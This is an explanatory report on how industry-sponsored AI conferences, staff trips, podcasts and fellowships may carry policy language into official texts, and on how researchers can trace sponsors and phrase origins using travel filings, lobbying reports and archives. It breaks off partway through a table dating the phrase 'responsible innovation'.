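# Sponsored conferences, trade events and podcasts as channels for AI policy language

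## What sponsored AI policy events are, and how they could change official language

Sponsored AI policy events are conferences, expos, trips, courses and briefings about artificial intelligence that are paid for, wholly or partly, by someone with a stake in AI policy. The sponsors include chip makers, software companies, investors, trade associations and advocacy groups, and the guests include legislators and their staff, regulators and ministers. Podcasts run by companies or investors reach many of the same people between events. People who study lobbying are interested in these channels because officials may adopt the language they hear there, and the words a government uses to describe AI can affect which problems it looks for and which remedies it considers. It is easy to be mistaken about whether a government actually got a phrase from a particular event.

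In autumn 2025 the New Hampshire branch of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, held a panel on a proposed "Right to Compute". The phrase refers to a claimed right to own computers and run AI on them, which government could limit only for strong reasons. NH Journal reported that the panel included Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative, and Juliana Heerschap of the Abundance Institute, a Utah-based policy group. On 1 December the phrase appeared in an official text, House Bill 1124, "relative to the right to compute", which Ammon sponsored, according to FastDemocracy's page tracking the bill.

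An advocacy group could not have given Ammon his wording, because he had already sponsored a bill of this kind. That bill had stalled, and he was promising to refile it. Montana had passed its own Right to Compute Act, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), that spring. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the market-oriented R Street Institute, claims in the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he has advocated a "right to compute" in the broad sense for 34 years.

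Exposure, uptake and policy effect are separate claims. Exposure means that an official heard or read a phrase at an event or on a podcast, as the other lawmakers in the New Hampshire audience did. Uptake means that an official or agency began to use the phrase, or used it more. The state House did so in March 2026, when it passed the bill by voice vote after a committee had backed it 15–0, though nobody has shown that the event panel contributed to this. Policy effect means that a decision, rule or budget differs from what it would have been without the phrase or framing. The New Hampshire bill produced no new rule. It went to interim study and, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), did not become law. Even if it had, that would not have proved a policy effect. Business NH Magazine reported that the House killed several proposals for precautions on data centres and AI during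 the same two days of sessions, so it might have passed the same bill under a plainer title.

### The kinds of event

At a trade expo, companies buy floor space and officials attend alongside customers. Keynote speeches reach those officials directly and many more through the press. A well-known example is CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner. A year later, at CES, he said it was "nearly here". Goldman (2026) reported this with some doubt in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*.

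A company that runs its own summit picks the speakers and writes the session titles. *The AI Factory* is a session with Huang from a summit run by the network-equipment maker Cisco, where the other speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen. The title is a small example of policy vocabulary, because "factory" suggests a place that makes things and hires people, while "data centre" suggests a shed that uses a lot of electricity.

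Staff trips take officials or their aides out of the office for days, and someone else pays for their travel, hotel or meals. Paid travel matters most to those with the least money of their own. One New Hampshire legislator said in NH Journal that the state's legislators earn $100 a year and attend American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) conferences using their own money, campaign funds, or partial reimbursement where the law allows. ALEC is a conservative organisation in which state legislators and private-sector members adopt model bills together. By its own count, its 2025 annual meeting drew over 1,600 people, including close to 500 state lawmakers.

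Training courses teach vocabulary, and students seldom ask who chose the definitions they learn to use. Cisco offered free AI courses alongside its summit recordings, including one on basic AI concepts and how to use AI in a business. The most closely studied course of this type taught economics, not AI, to US federal judges.

An accelerator institute is a business or nonprofit that calls itself an institute and promotes AI adoption through summits, reports, training and podcasts, often with sponsors' money. Visitors can't tell from the name how it is funded. More conventional policy institutes can make a small group of people seem larger than it is. Heerschap of the Abundance Institute spoke on the New Hampshire panel. A few months later Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the same institute who also works at the University of Texas law school, hosted a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode on Montana's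 act and why other states might copy it (Frazier and Cotton, 2026). A legislator who heard both could easily have taken them for independent voices.

Branded podcasts belong to a company, its investors or an events business, and serve their interests as well as their listeners'. The most important one in Washington is *All-In*, whose hosts are technology investors. In July 2025 the Trump administration unveiled its AI Action Plan at a live event that *All-In* hosted with the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and tech investors. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, was by then the White House "AI czar" (Fortune, 2025). The guest list in NYSE's *Winning the AI Race* also included start-up founders. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) traced the plan's agenda to "the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires". That may well be right, but the plan is a poor example of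 officials learning a phrase from a podcast, because one of the podcast's hosts had become an official himself.

### Policy vocabulary and framing

Policy vocabulary is the recurring words and phrases used to describe a problem and its remedies in laws, plans, hearings and official speeches. Framing is presenting an issue in a way that draws attention to some causes, values and remedies and away from others. A framing can stay the same even when the vocabulary changes completely, and two people can use the same word while framing the issue in opposite ways.

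President Biden's 2023 executive order, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety-test results to the federal government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Associated Press described the revoked policies as "guardrails". The hosts of the July 2025 summit, in an announcement preserved as Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025), praised Trump's own order as one to "remove barriers to American leadership in AI". Both words can describe the same duty on developers, but they place the burden of proof on different people. Anyone who removes a guardrail has to explain why doing so is safe, while anyone who wants to keep a barrier has to explain why it is needed. "Safeguard" and "red tape" differ in the same way.

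Ammon gave the New Hampshire audience a third comparison of this kind, likening it to registering printing presses with the king. Heerschap stated the purpose openly, saying that under right-to-compute laws, "The burden of proof goes back on the government." House Bill 1124 would have written that shift into law by forbidding state bodies to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources unless a compelling government interest made it necessary. A framing can therefore become the working part of a statute, where it has much more effect than a slogan.

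Heerschap also promised "aggressive guardrails", by which she meant limits on the government. Anyone counting the word "guardrails" in transcripts would group her with people who want AI companies regulated.

### Five routes from an event to an official text

An organiser who chooses the agenda can influence officials without persuading them of anything. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence on AI policy, reports a British policy expert's claim that companies hold workshops for policymakers which settle what the salient harms are. Another interviewee complained that the heavy attention to text and image generation leaves police, military and surveillance uses out of the conversation. If agendas influence officials in this way, attendees' later memos and bills would match the event's topics and omissions more closely than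 the documents of colleagues who stayed away. To spot the omissions, a researcher would need a list of what other bodies were raising at the time. A lopsided programme is not always the work of a sponsor. Senator Chuck Schumer controlled the guest list for the closed forum on AI he convened in September 2023, where thirteen of the 22 reported attendees were tech chief executives, according to Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*.

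Respected speakers can also make a phrase familiar by repeating it. If they do, the phrase should have a datable start and spread outward from the speakers with the largest audiences. The best evidence would be official speeches that name those speakers as the authority. Something close to this happened in Brussels in May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Their letter traced it to remarks by Altman, Huang and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. If the scientists are right about the source, this is good evidence that an official adopted the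 executives' claim, but not that the EU budget changed as a result or that the remarks reached her through an event.

It is unclear who first suggested replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in American official language, so the switch is not a clear case of change through repetition. In late September 2026 Trump signed an order making the new term standard across the executive branch. Huang had been using it heavily, and when he slipped back to "AI" at the White House he corrected himself, saying "I am going to get good at this", according to Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*. Lawler also reported that Trump had asked for alternative names on social media and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had used "superintelligence" for years. Trump had already said of the old name at the July 2025 summit, "artificial, I can't stand it", as PC Gamer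 reported. Companies also took up the government's wording, and their representatives told Lawler that they would say "SI" when dealing with the federal government. In December some agencies were still writing "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The most consequential part of the order is probably its instruction to the president's science adviser to draft a legal definition within 60 days, reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, because a definition can decide which systems a rule covers.

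Ready-made text appeals to legislators with little staff or time. ALEC approved 44 model policies at its 2025 meeting. An advocacy group drafted one of them, a bill against state taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI, and public and private members approved it together, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025). Any legislative member could then introduce it in their own legislature. Copying leaves the clearest trace of all the routes, including long runs of identical words, the same odd definitions and sometimes the same mistakes. The direction of copying still needs checking. ALEC's right-to-compute model is essentially identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute, and New Hampshire's bill mirrors the ALEC model. Shared wording alone cannot show whether a legislator found the text at a conference or on a website. It would help to know whether members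 who attended introduced the bill more often than members who did not.

Social ties and status affect whom an official believes. Trump told the July 2025 summit that he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia, a company he had never heard of. He said he later understood why its position was so hard to challenge: "Then I got to know Jensen, and now I see why" (Fortune, 2025). If acquaintance itself changes officials' views, an official's wording should move towards a new friend's after they meet, but not towards that of a rival with an equally good argument. Trump's story fits this order of events, but it is one anecdote, told on stage with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in the audience, and Trump may have learned something true about the chip market.

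Private access is the hardest route to observe because it leaves few records. *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) reports Huang's remark in June 2026 that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) describes a call that September, when Trump phoned Huang on stage at *All-In*'s summit and the two sided against people who fear catastrophe from AI. Most such conversations are not public, so a researcher would look for evidence in calendars, visitor logs and released emails, and for a company's unpublished wording in an official draft. Private access also makes it harder to attribute a shared phrase to a particular event, since a chief executive and a president could have exchanged it privately. Ordinary lobbying creates the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, NetChoice,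 a trade association of internet businesses, sent New Hampshire legislators written testimony supporting the right-to-compute bill (Hedger, 2026, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*).

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Much of what researchers know about these routes in AI policy comes from asking people who observe them. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each 40 to 60 minutes long. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, along with academics, researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. Wei and colleagues asked them which mechanisms of industry influence mattered most, then coded the transcripts.

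Agenda-setting, which the study defines as any effort by companies to stress some perspectives over others or to define the regulatory problem in their own favour, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, meaning direct dealings with policymakers, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence scholars who then influence officials, came up in ten, information management, the selective release or withholding of facts, in nine, and media capture in seven. The study does not count sponsored events separately. Interviewees mentioned salon dinners and panels under advocacy, workshops under agenda-setting, and media events that companies co-host under media capture. One described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition".

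The numbers are a useful early guide, but they measure how widely a group of experts shared a concern, not how strongly a mechanism works. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which probably raised the counts for the mechanisms listed. They did not choose their sample at random, and they contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviews also have more general limits. People forget where they picked up a phrase, so interviews can rarely establish when they did. Interviewees also cannot report what an official would have written without attending a sponsored event.

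The study's larger subject was regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads policy to serve the industry at the public's expense. Capture requires both industry influence and harm to the public, so a phrase that passes from a summit into a statute does not prove capture unless the statute is also shown to be worse for the public. That is hard to judge, since the interviewees alone named 14 different goals that AI regulation might serve. Another taxonomy of capture mechanisms appeared in 2026, but a taxonomy cannot determine what is in the public interest. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured.

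The charge of regulatory capture is also part of the policy language used at these events. In the older economic theory, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Ammon made this argument on the New Hampshire panel, warning that a firm that can put "barriers to entry" in front of its competition has a monopoly. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared instead that companies would get weak rules or none.

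### The case for these events

Officials who regulate AI need to understand it, and companies have much of that knowledge. Industry released 51 major machine-learning models in 2023 and academia released 15, according to Oxford Political Review, which also described how governments lost technical staff through decades of outsourcing. Wei and colleagues called some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are building. Companies may also have honest reasons to teach officials, since badly drafted rules cost them money. When Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to members of Congress in 2023, the lawmakers who co-hosted the session said its purpose was to "educate" their colleagues. The session probably did educate them, although many reacted as if they were watching a magic show.

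A problem with sponsored events is that the same people both teach officials and promote the sponsor's interests. A congressional interviewee recalled a hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer. The same interviewee observed that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to back the most extreme forms of regulation. Expertise may help staff reject bad ideas, or staff may absorb the industry's outlook along with its facts. One way to distinguish these explanations is to compare officials taught by sponsors with officials who learned the same material from someone with nothing to sell. If both groups arrive at the same wording, the sponsor's influence was mostly educational.

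## Finding out who paid for an event and what the money bought

A researcher who wants to compare officials taught by sponsors with officials taught by someone else has to know who the sponsors were, and an event's own website is seldom enough. The quickest way is to start with the organiser's legal form and parent body, then look at the sponsors and what the organiser offered them, then the speakers, and finally the official records. Lobbying reports contain almost nothing about events, though many people start with them because they include dollar figures.

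### The organiser and its parent

In the United States most policy institutes are nonprofits, and their tax status is a better guide to what they are than their names. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, which can receive tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, and a 501(c)(6) is usually a trade association funded by its members' dues. All of them file a public annual return, Form 990, which lists their officers, income, larger grants and related organisations, but most can leave their donors' names off the public copy. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so it is often easier to trace funding from a foundation's return than from that of the institute it funded. Returns tend to appear a year or more after the event, which makes them less useful for studying a bill currently under consideration.

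The related organisations are worth looking up first. The ITI Institute, which took House aides to Austin in May 2026, is a charity, but its parent, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), is a trade association that lobbies Congress on AI for technology companies.

Sometimes the companies that host a trip also fund its organiser directly. Center Forward, a centrist 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its donors, sent three groups of House aides to Seattle, San Francisco and Vancouver, starting on 29 July 2026. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reported that companies on the itinerary had provided part of Center Forward's funding. The hosts included a fusion start-up that hopes to power AI data centres.

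### What sponsors get at the AI+ Expo

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded to work on American competitiveness in AI. It holds the AI+ Expo each year at Washington's convention centre, most recently from 7 to 9 May 2026, when it ran for the third time. Entry is free, so the money must come from sponsors, exhibitors and SCSP itself. In a press release announcing Google's return as a sponsor, SCSP (2026) reported that the 2025 Expo had 36 sponsors and 156 exhibitors.

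Attendance is harder to establish. SCSP counted more than 15,000 people in 2025. Two weeks before the 2026 event, SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari (2026), offered exhibitors an audience of "over 20,000 leaders" in *The Countdown is On*. SCSP's *AI+ Expo 2027*, the sales page for next year's event, gives a figure of 18,000 registered attendees. SCSP calls them key decision makers, although its list of their job titles includes students. The Saturday was a family day. These totals don't show how many officials came.

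The programme is better evidence. Bajraktari billed four members of Congress, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, under secretaries from the commerce and energy departments and the governor of Mississippi. He also billed two Google executives, the head of its public-sector business and a vice president of Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were due to show products on the demonstration stage.

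Google both paid and spoke, but the payment did not necessarily buy the speaking slots, since most organisers of an AI conference would want Google on stage anyway. A sponsorship contract, or a price list that includes speaking rights, would settle the matter. SCSP publishes its booth prices, which run from $2,200 for a start-up's stand to $50,500 for 900 square feet. It advertises brand visibility, side events and "relationship-building moments" to sponsors, but does not list prices for these. Partners also ran their own sessions in 2026, including policy discussions, so a researcher who collected only the main-stage programme would miss the part of the Expo where sponsors had most control. SCSP's pitch to exhibitors also suggests that they can shape the message, with the line "The Future of American Innovation, as Defined by You".

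SCSP also recorded its weekly show, *The President's Tech Brief*, on the exhibition floor. So an official could hear the same phrase from SCSP on a stage in May and on a podcast in June, and anyone counting exposures should treat the two as one source.

The company named AI Accelerator Institute is much more commercial. It runs summits where vendors pay to meet people who build or buy AI systems. There is little evidence that it reaches officials. A government data chief on one of its panels would count as exposure to vendors' language, mostly about purchasing. To claim more, a researcher would need to find lawmakers or regulators on its attendance lists, or its wording in an official text. The ITI Institute and SCSP look like more promising places to search, though neither has "accelerator" in its name.

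### Travel filings

Trips are the best documented of all sponsored events. House members and aides who take a privately paid trip need advance approval from the House Committee on Ethics, and they must file papers with the Clerk of the House within 15 days of returning. The papers include the invitation, the names of everyone invited and everyone who went, an hour-by-hour agenda, and what the sponsor spent on the traveller. A sponsor who knowingly lies on the forms risks prosecution. The committee still presents its *Travel Regulations* (2021) as the rules in force.

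Congress tightened the limits in 2007 by barring groups that retain lobbyists from paying for most trips longer than a day. The House applies this limit to nonprofits and companies alike, based on whether the sponsor itself employs or retains a registered lobbyist. A sister organisation's lobbyists do not trigger the limit, but they are not allowed to help plan the trip.

Groups quickly found gaps in the travel restrictions. Roll Call's *Heritage Foundation Illustrates Travel Restriction Loopholes* (2012) described a three-day retreat at the Four Seasons in Philadelphia, for which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, paid more than $50,000. Heritage alumni had set up a separate lobbying body two years earlier, so the think tank could pay without breaking the rules. The Congressional Institute, which is not registered to lobby, sponsored a quarter of all private House trips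 between 2012 and 2023, according to Capital News Service's *Lobbyists use nonprofits to sponsor trips for House* (2024). At least three quarters of its board members in those years were registered lobbyists while they served, and groups such as the Business Roundtable paid it nearly $3 million a year in dues.

The Senate's travel rules are looser than the House's for charities but stricter about lobbyists at events. *Regulations and Guidelines for Privately Sponsored Travel* (2025), from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, allows a 501(c)(3) to pay for a three-day trip even if it employs lobbyists. In Roll Call's *Education Traveling on Whose Dime* (2012), Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen called that exception "the AIPAC loophole", after the pro-Israel lobby, which spent nearly $1 million on lobbying in the year Congress wrote the rules. No registered lobbyist may speak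 on a multi-day Senate trip. In the House, the ban on lobbyists accompanying travellers covers only the journey there and back.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Charity that employs lobbyists | One day of activities | Up to three days within the continental US |
| Sponsor without lobbyists | Four days, counting the journey | Three days, not counting the journey |
| Lobbyist as a speaker on a multi-day trip | Allowed at the destination | Not allowed |
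| Fellows on an outside body's payroll | Outside the rules | Inside the rules |
| Washington events for Washington staff | No sponsored travel, so no filing | No sponsored travel, so no filing |
| Deadline for filing after the trip | 15 days | 30 days |

These papers omit some payments. A sponsor has to name another funder only if that funder's money was meant for the trip, so general donations and membership dues, which fund most institutes, go unmentioned. The Senate does define earmarked money broadly, and includes gifts made with even an informal suggestion that they go toward congressional travel.

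Under a House exemption for trade shows, a company that pays for a booth, or for advertising at an event that would take place even if no lawmakers attended, does not count as a trip sponsor and need not appear on the form. IRE's *Student-built database shows lawmakers skirting travel rules* lists the Consumer Technology Association, which runs CES, among the leading sponsors of House travel. An aide could spend a day at CES at the association's expense and correctly file a form that names none of the exhibitors whose money supports the show.

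Events in Washington are the largest gap in travel disclosures, because staff who attend them have no trip to report. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Travel* defines sponsored travel as travel outside the duty station, and the House does not allow sponsored trips within 35 miles of the Capitol. On 24 July 2026 the Lexington Institute, a think tank, held a conference in the Rayburn House Office Building, with ten-minute speeches by policymakers, executives and scholars on AI, data centres, antitrust and China, as ITIF's *Capitol Hill Conference on AI, Cyber, & Tech Policy Priorities* (2026) announced. Congressional staff could have attended between meetings, and a researcher would need the organiser's sign-in sheet to know who did.

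### Three days in Austin

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides had spent three days in Austin with technology companies, and that four days after their return Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI law. The draft would require large AI developers to undergo third-party safety audits twice a year and would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. ITI, the parent of the trip's sponsor, had been lobbying for a federal law that overrides state ones, and it praised the draft.

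The travel papers correct some of the details. The Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) and its attachments date the trip to 26 to 28 May, so the draft appeared seven days after the return, on 4 June. One traveller had approval to stay until 31 May without the institute paying for her flight home, which may explain the four-day figure. The institute invited 77 people, the ethics committee approved 12, and ten went. Valerie Foushee's legislative director, whom Shaw counted among the travellers, was one of the two who dropped out. Ted Lieu's legislative director did go, as did three Energy and Commerce Committee lawyers, an adviser to the House majority whip and staff from the homeland security, foreign affairs and China committees.

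On the first evening they visited Google and then had dinner with speakers from Nvidia, Zoom and ITI. On the second day they visited a university supercomputer, Schneider Electric, Dell, a minor-league ballpark where staff explained how teams use AI, an Amazon warehouse, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and a robotics laboratory, then had dinner at Cisco. They spent the third day at AMD and Samsung.

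The final agenda lists 34 speakers. Eleven have titles in policy, government relations or public affairs, including all four from Google and its sister company Waymo. Four come from the University of Texas. No speaker represents a consumer group, a union or a regulator. The institute also filed its original agenda, but several companies changed speakers before the aides arrived, so a researcher matching phrases to people should use the version updated after the trip.

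The institute paid $1,774 for one committee lawyer, John Lin, according to the form that the Clerk of the House (2026) published. At that rate, ten aides would have cost it less than $18,000. The amount does not include what the companies spent on demonstrations and executives' time. The institute said that it was the "sole organizer and sponsor", that its purpose was to educate, and that no other body provided money or help to finance the trip. Even if accurate, this account does not show who funds the institute. The trip lasted more than one day, which the House does not allow when the sponsor has its own registered lobbyist. The institute must therefore have certified that it had none, while its parent lobbied on the same subject.

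The timing is weak evidence of influence. The draft is 269 pages long, too much to write in a week, so most of it must have existed before the aides left. ITI had been asking Congress for a federal override of state laws through ordinary lobbying since long before May, and the idea would have reached the drafters without the trip. The draft also requires audits, whereas ITI favours voluntary safety standards. The official agenda has no session on state laws, though outsiders cannot know what people discussed over dinner.

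Selection is a further problem. The institute says it chose its guests because they handled AI, chips, energy and related issues, so some of them were likely to work on an AI bill with or without the trip. Shaw's headline describes the travellers as staff who were drafting the bill, and the committee lawyers may well have worked on it. Lin wrote beforehand that the trip would "inform my work on the Committee's legislative and oversight efforts". But nobody from Obernolte's or Trahan's own office went. The institute had invited two of Obernolte's staff and none of Trahan's.

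The forms also contain small samples of officials' language from before the event, which are rare and very useful. House travellers must explain in advance how a trip relates to their job. Yuichiro Kakutani, an aide on the China committee, wrote on 24 April that he worked on "winning the tech competition against China", according to a filing with the Clerk of the House. He was using the phrase a month before the trip to Austin, so he could not have picked it up there. The trip was titled "Building the American Tech Stack", but an aide who used those words in June 2026 might have learned them from the government, because President Trump had signed an order on exporting the "American AI technology stack" in July 2025.

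Better evidence would be two versions of the bill, one from mid-May and one from early June, with a company's wording only in the later one. The 67 invited aides who did not go are also useful for comparison, because the institute picked them by the same criteria as the ten who went.

Trips with different hosts are also worth comparing. A month before the Austin trip, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, organised a trip to Los Angeles for ten congressional aides. The agenda, in the Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*, includes a briefing from NBCUniversal on piracy, a session at Universal Music on licensing songs to train AI, and a "theme park experience". Aides on that trip would have heard AI training described by the owners of the material, while aides in Austin would have heard it described by Google. If sponsored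 travel changes vocabulary, the two groups should have come home talking differently about copyright.

### Lobbying reports

Companies and groups that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The reports list their lobbyists, the bills and issues they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and a rounded total of their spending. Filers do not have to name the officials they met or describe what they said to them.

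*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), added up the lobbying reports for July to September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The $7.5 million may not include any of the companies' spending on events. The total covers contacts with officials and the work that supports them. A speech to a public conference is not a lobbying contact under the Act, and a booth or a sponsorship can come out of the marketing budget. When Nvidia's policy director spoke at the Austin dinner, the ITI Institute reported the food, and Nvidia had no form to file about the evening. Trade associations report their lobbying separately, so a company that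 works through one appears to lobby less than it does. The three companies also want different things. POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, so their combined spending is not the budget of one side.

Lobbyists and the organisations that employ them file a semiannual report listing campaign contributions and certain other payments, including the cost of events to honour officials and of meetings, retreats or conferences held by officials or in their name. A company that paid for a caucus's AI conference should list the payment. If a nonprofit held the same conference under its own name, with the same lawmakers on stage, the company would usually have nothing to report.

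Disclosure is also incomplete. According to Election Law Blog, the Center for Public Integrity found more than 20 companies and trade associations that had not disclosed payments to nonprofits aligned with officials or to events honouring officials. In every case another company had disclosed a payment linked to the same event, though some of the omissions were legal. A researcher can easily repeat this comparison by finding an event in one sponsor's report, then checking whether the other companies named on the invitation reported payments.

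### The European register

The European Union's Transparency Register is based on a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It covers companies, trade associations, think tanks and campaign groups. Registrants name the EU laws and policies they follow and estimate their yearly spending. The register's definition of lobbying includes organising or taking part in conferences and events, and American law has no equally direct provision.

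The estimate is a single band for the whole year, so it does not separate the cost of a summit in Brussels from salaries and position papers. The register is more useful for finding out who funds an organiser. Bodies that do not represent commercial interests must give their main sources of funding and name large contributors, information that many American charities never make public.

European Commissioners publish their meetings with lobbyists, and members of the European Parliament must declare events where someone else paid for their travel or hotel. When scientists complained that Ursula von der Leyen had taken her forecast about AI from company executives, the Commission's list of meetings was an obvious place to check whether she had recently met any of them. A listed meeting would show that she could have heard the forecast there, but not what words were used.

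### Records requests

Freedom of information requests are slow, but they are the only way to get many important documents. The federal act covers agencies but not Congress or the president's closest staff, so it can't be used to get drafts of the Obernolte and Trahan bill unless someone sent one to an agency for comment. State laws vary in whether they cover legislators.

For the AI+ Expo, a researcher could ask the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, both of which had leaders on the programme, for the invitation, emails with SCSP and its sponsors, every draft of the speech, and any memo that staff wrote afterwards. The drafts are the most useful, because they can show when a phrase from an organiser's briefing note entered the official's text. If an official attended SCSP's ticketed evening reception at the Waldorf Astoria for free, the agency's ethics staff may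 have approved it in writing. Agencies also report twice a year to the Office of Government Ethics on larger travel payments they accept from outside bodies.

### Philanthropies, safety groups and fellowships

Funders with nothing to sell also pay to teach officials about AI, and they can have strong views about what the law should be. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A fellow who works in an office for a year has far more chances to affect its policy language than a company that hosts officials for three days, so fellowships are at least as worth examining as trips.

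The House travel rules don't count fellows as employees if the House doesn't pay them, so a fellow on a foundation's payroll could take a sponsored trip without filing. The Senate's definition of an employee includes fellows.

Lobbying arms are common on this side too. The Center for AI Safety, a charity best known for a 2023 statement on extinction risk, has a separate 501(c)(4) that lobbies. The two are set up like ITI and its institute, but without industry members, and a researcher should handle them the same way.

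Think tanks also teach congressional staff in Washington, where there is no travel to disclose. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is a six-week course for staff from both parties and both chambers, on AI policy "through a market-oriented lens". The institute is open about its outlook, but the sessions are off the record. A researcher could get the reading list and perhaps the names of graduates, but would have to ask the graduates what they heard.

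Universities are the natural comparison. The House exempts them from its restrictions on lobbyists and lets them sponsor longer trips. In February 2026, MIT invited a House science committee aide to a seminar on AI for senior congressional staff, according to papers from the Clerk of the House (2026). MIT has no AI product to defend in Congress, but many of its research partners do. Its funding therefore needs the same checks before anyone treats the staff it teaches as a neutral comparison group.

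## Establishing where a phrase came from: "responsible innovation" and "safety-first"

A sponsor can't have taught officials a phrase they already knew, so after learning who paid for an event, a researcher needs to find out how old its language is. The European Commission probably did more than any company to spread "responsible innovation," though the phrase sounds like corporate public relations. "Safety first" was a slogan in American steel mills and on American railways a century before anyone applied it to AI.

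### How to trace a phrase

The first step is to record the exact wording and list the variants that count as the same phrase. For "responsible innovation", these include "responsible research and innovation", its abbreviation RRI, and perhaps "responsible development". Translations also matter, since the Dutch name of the Dutch research council's Responsible Innovation programme is closer in meaning to "socially responsible innovation". Leaving out a variant can make the date wrong by decades. Genus and Iskandarova (2017), in *Responsible innovation*, found the two-word phrase in a title from 1972, while de Saille (2015), in *Innovating innovation policy*, dates "responsible research and innovation" to 2007.

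The next step is to search collections whose documents have reliable dates, such as parliamentary records, legal databases, newspapers and academic indexes. Company websites are harder to use because companies edit old pages. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, used archived copies and found that OpenAI had changed the label on one of its 2023 articles from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". Anyone relying on the live page would think the label had always been "Safety". Searches also return many irrelevant results. For *Two tribes or more?*, Randles, Tancoigne and Joly (2022) searched Google Scholar for the exact words "responsible research and innovation" and kept 107 of the 548 results. Most of the rest were articles that appeared beside a relevant one on a publisher's website.

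Each use then goes into a table with its date, the speaker and their employer, the venue, any source the speaker credits and the whole sentence. Researchers need the sentence because a word's meaning can change. In OpenAI's web articles, Wilfley and colleagues counted 143 uses of "policy" in 2017, 11 in 2021 and 122 in 2024. Most of the 2017 uses were a term from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. There, a "policy" is the rule by which the program picks its next action. The later uses include "usage policy" and "policy proposals". A researcher who only counted the word would have dated OpenAI's interest in public policy about six years too early.

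The earliest use in such a table is only the earliest that somebody recorded, kept and made searchable. The Dutch workshop where de Saille found the longer phrase took place in 2007, but the account she cites came out in 2009, and other workshops may have left no account. Two people can also combine the same ordinary words independently. The 1972 title belongs to an anonymous paper in *Nature*, and Genus and Iskandarova found so few titles between then and 2005 that it is an unlikely source for a European policy launched in 2011. To show that one user got a phrase from another, a researcher needs evidence that connects them, such as a citation, a meeting they both attended or a definition copied word for word. Shanley (2021), in *Imagining the future through revisiting the past*, makes the related point that this field has several possible histories, including some that nobody has told.

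### How the European Commission got "responsible innovation"

The record below combines the searches by Genus and Iskandarova; de Saille; Randles and colleagues; and Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (*An unfinished journey?*, 2021).

| Date | Wording | Where it appeared | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | "responsible innovation" | Title of an anonymous paper in *Nature* | Genus and Iskandarova |
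| 2002–2006 | "responsible research and application of science and technology" | Aims of a Commission research programme | Owen and colleagues |
| 2003 | "responsible innovation" | Title of a paper on technology assessment by Tomas Hellström | Randles and colleagues |
| 2004 | "responsible development" | Commission strategy on nanotechnology | de Saille |
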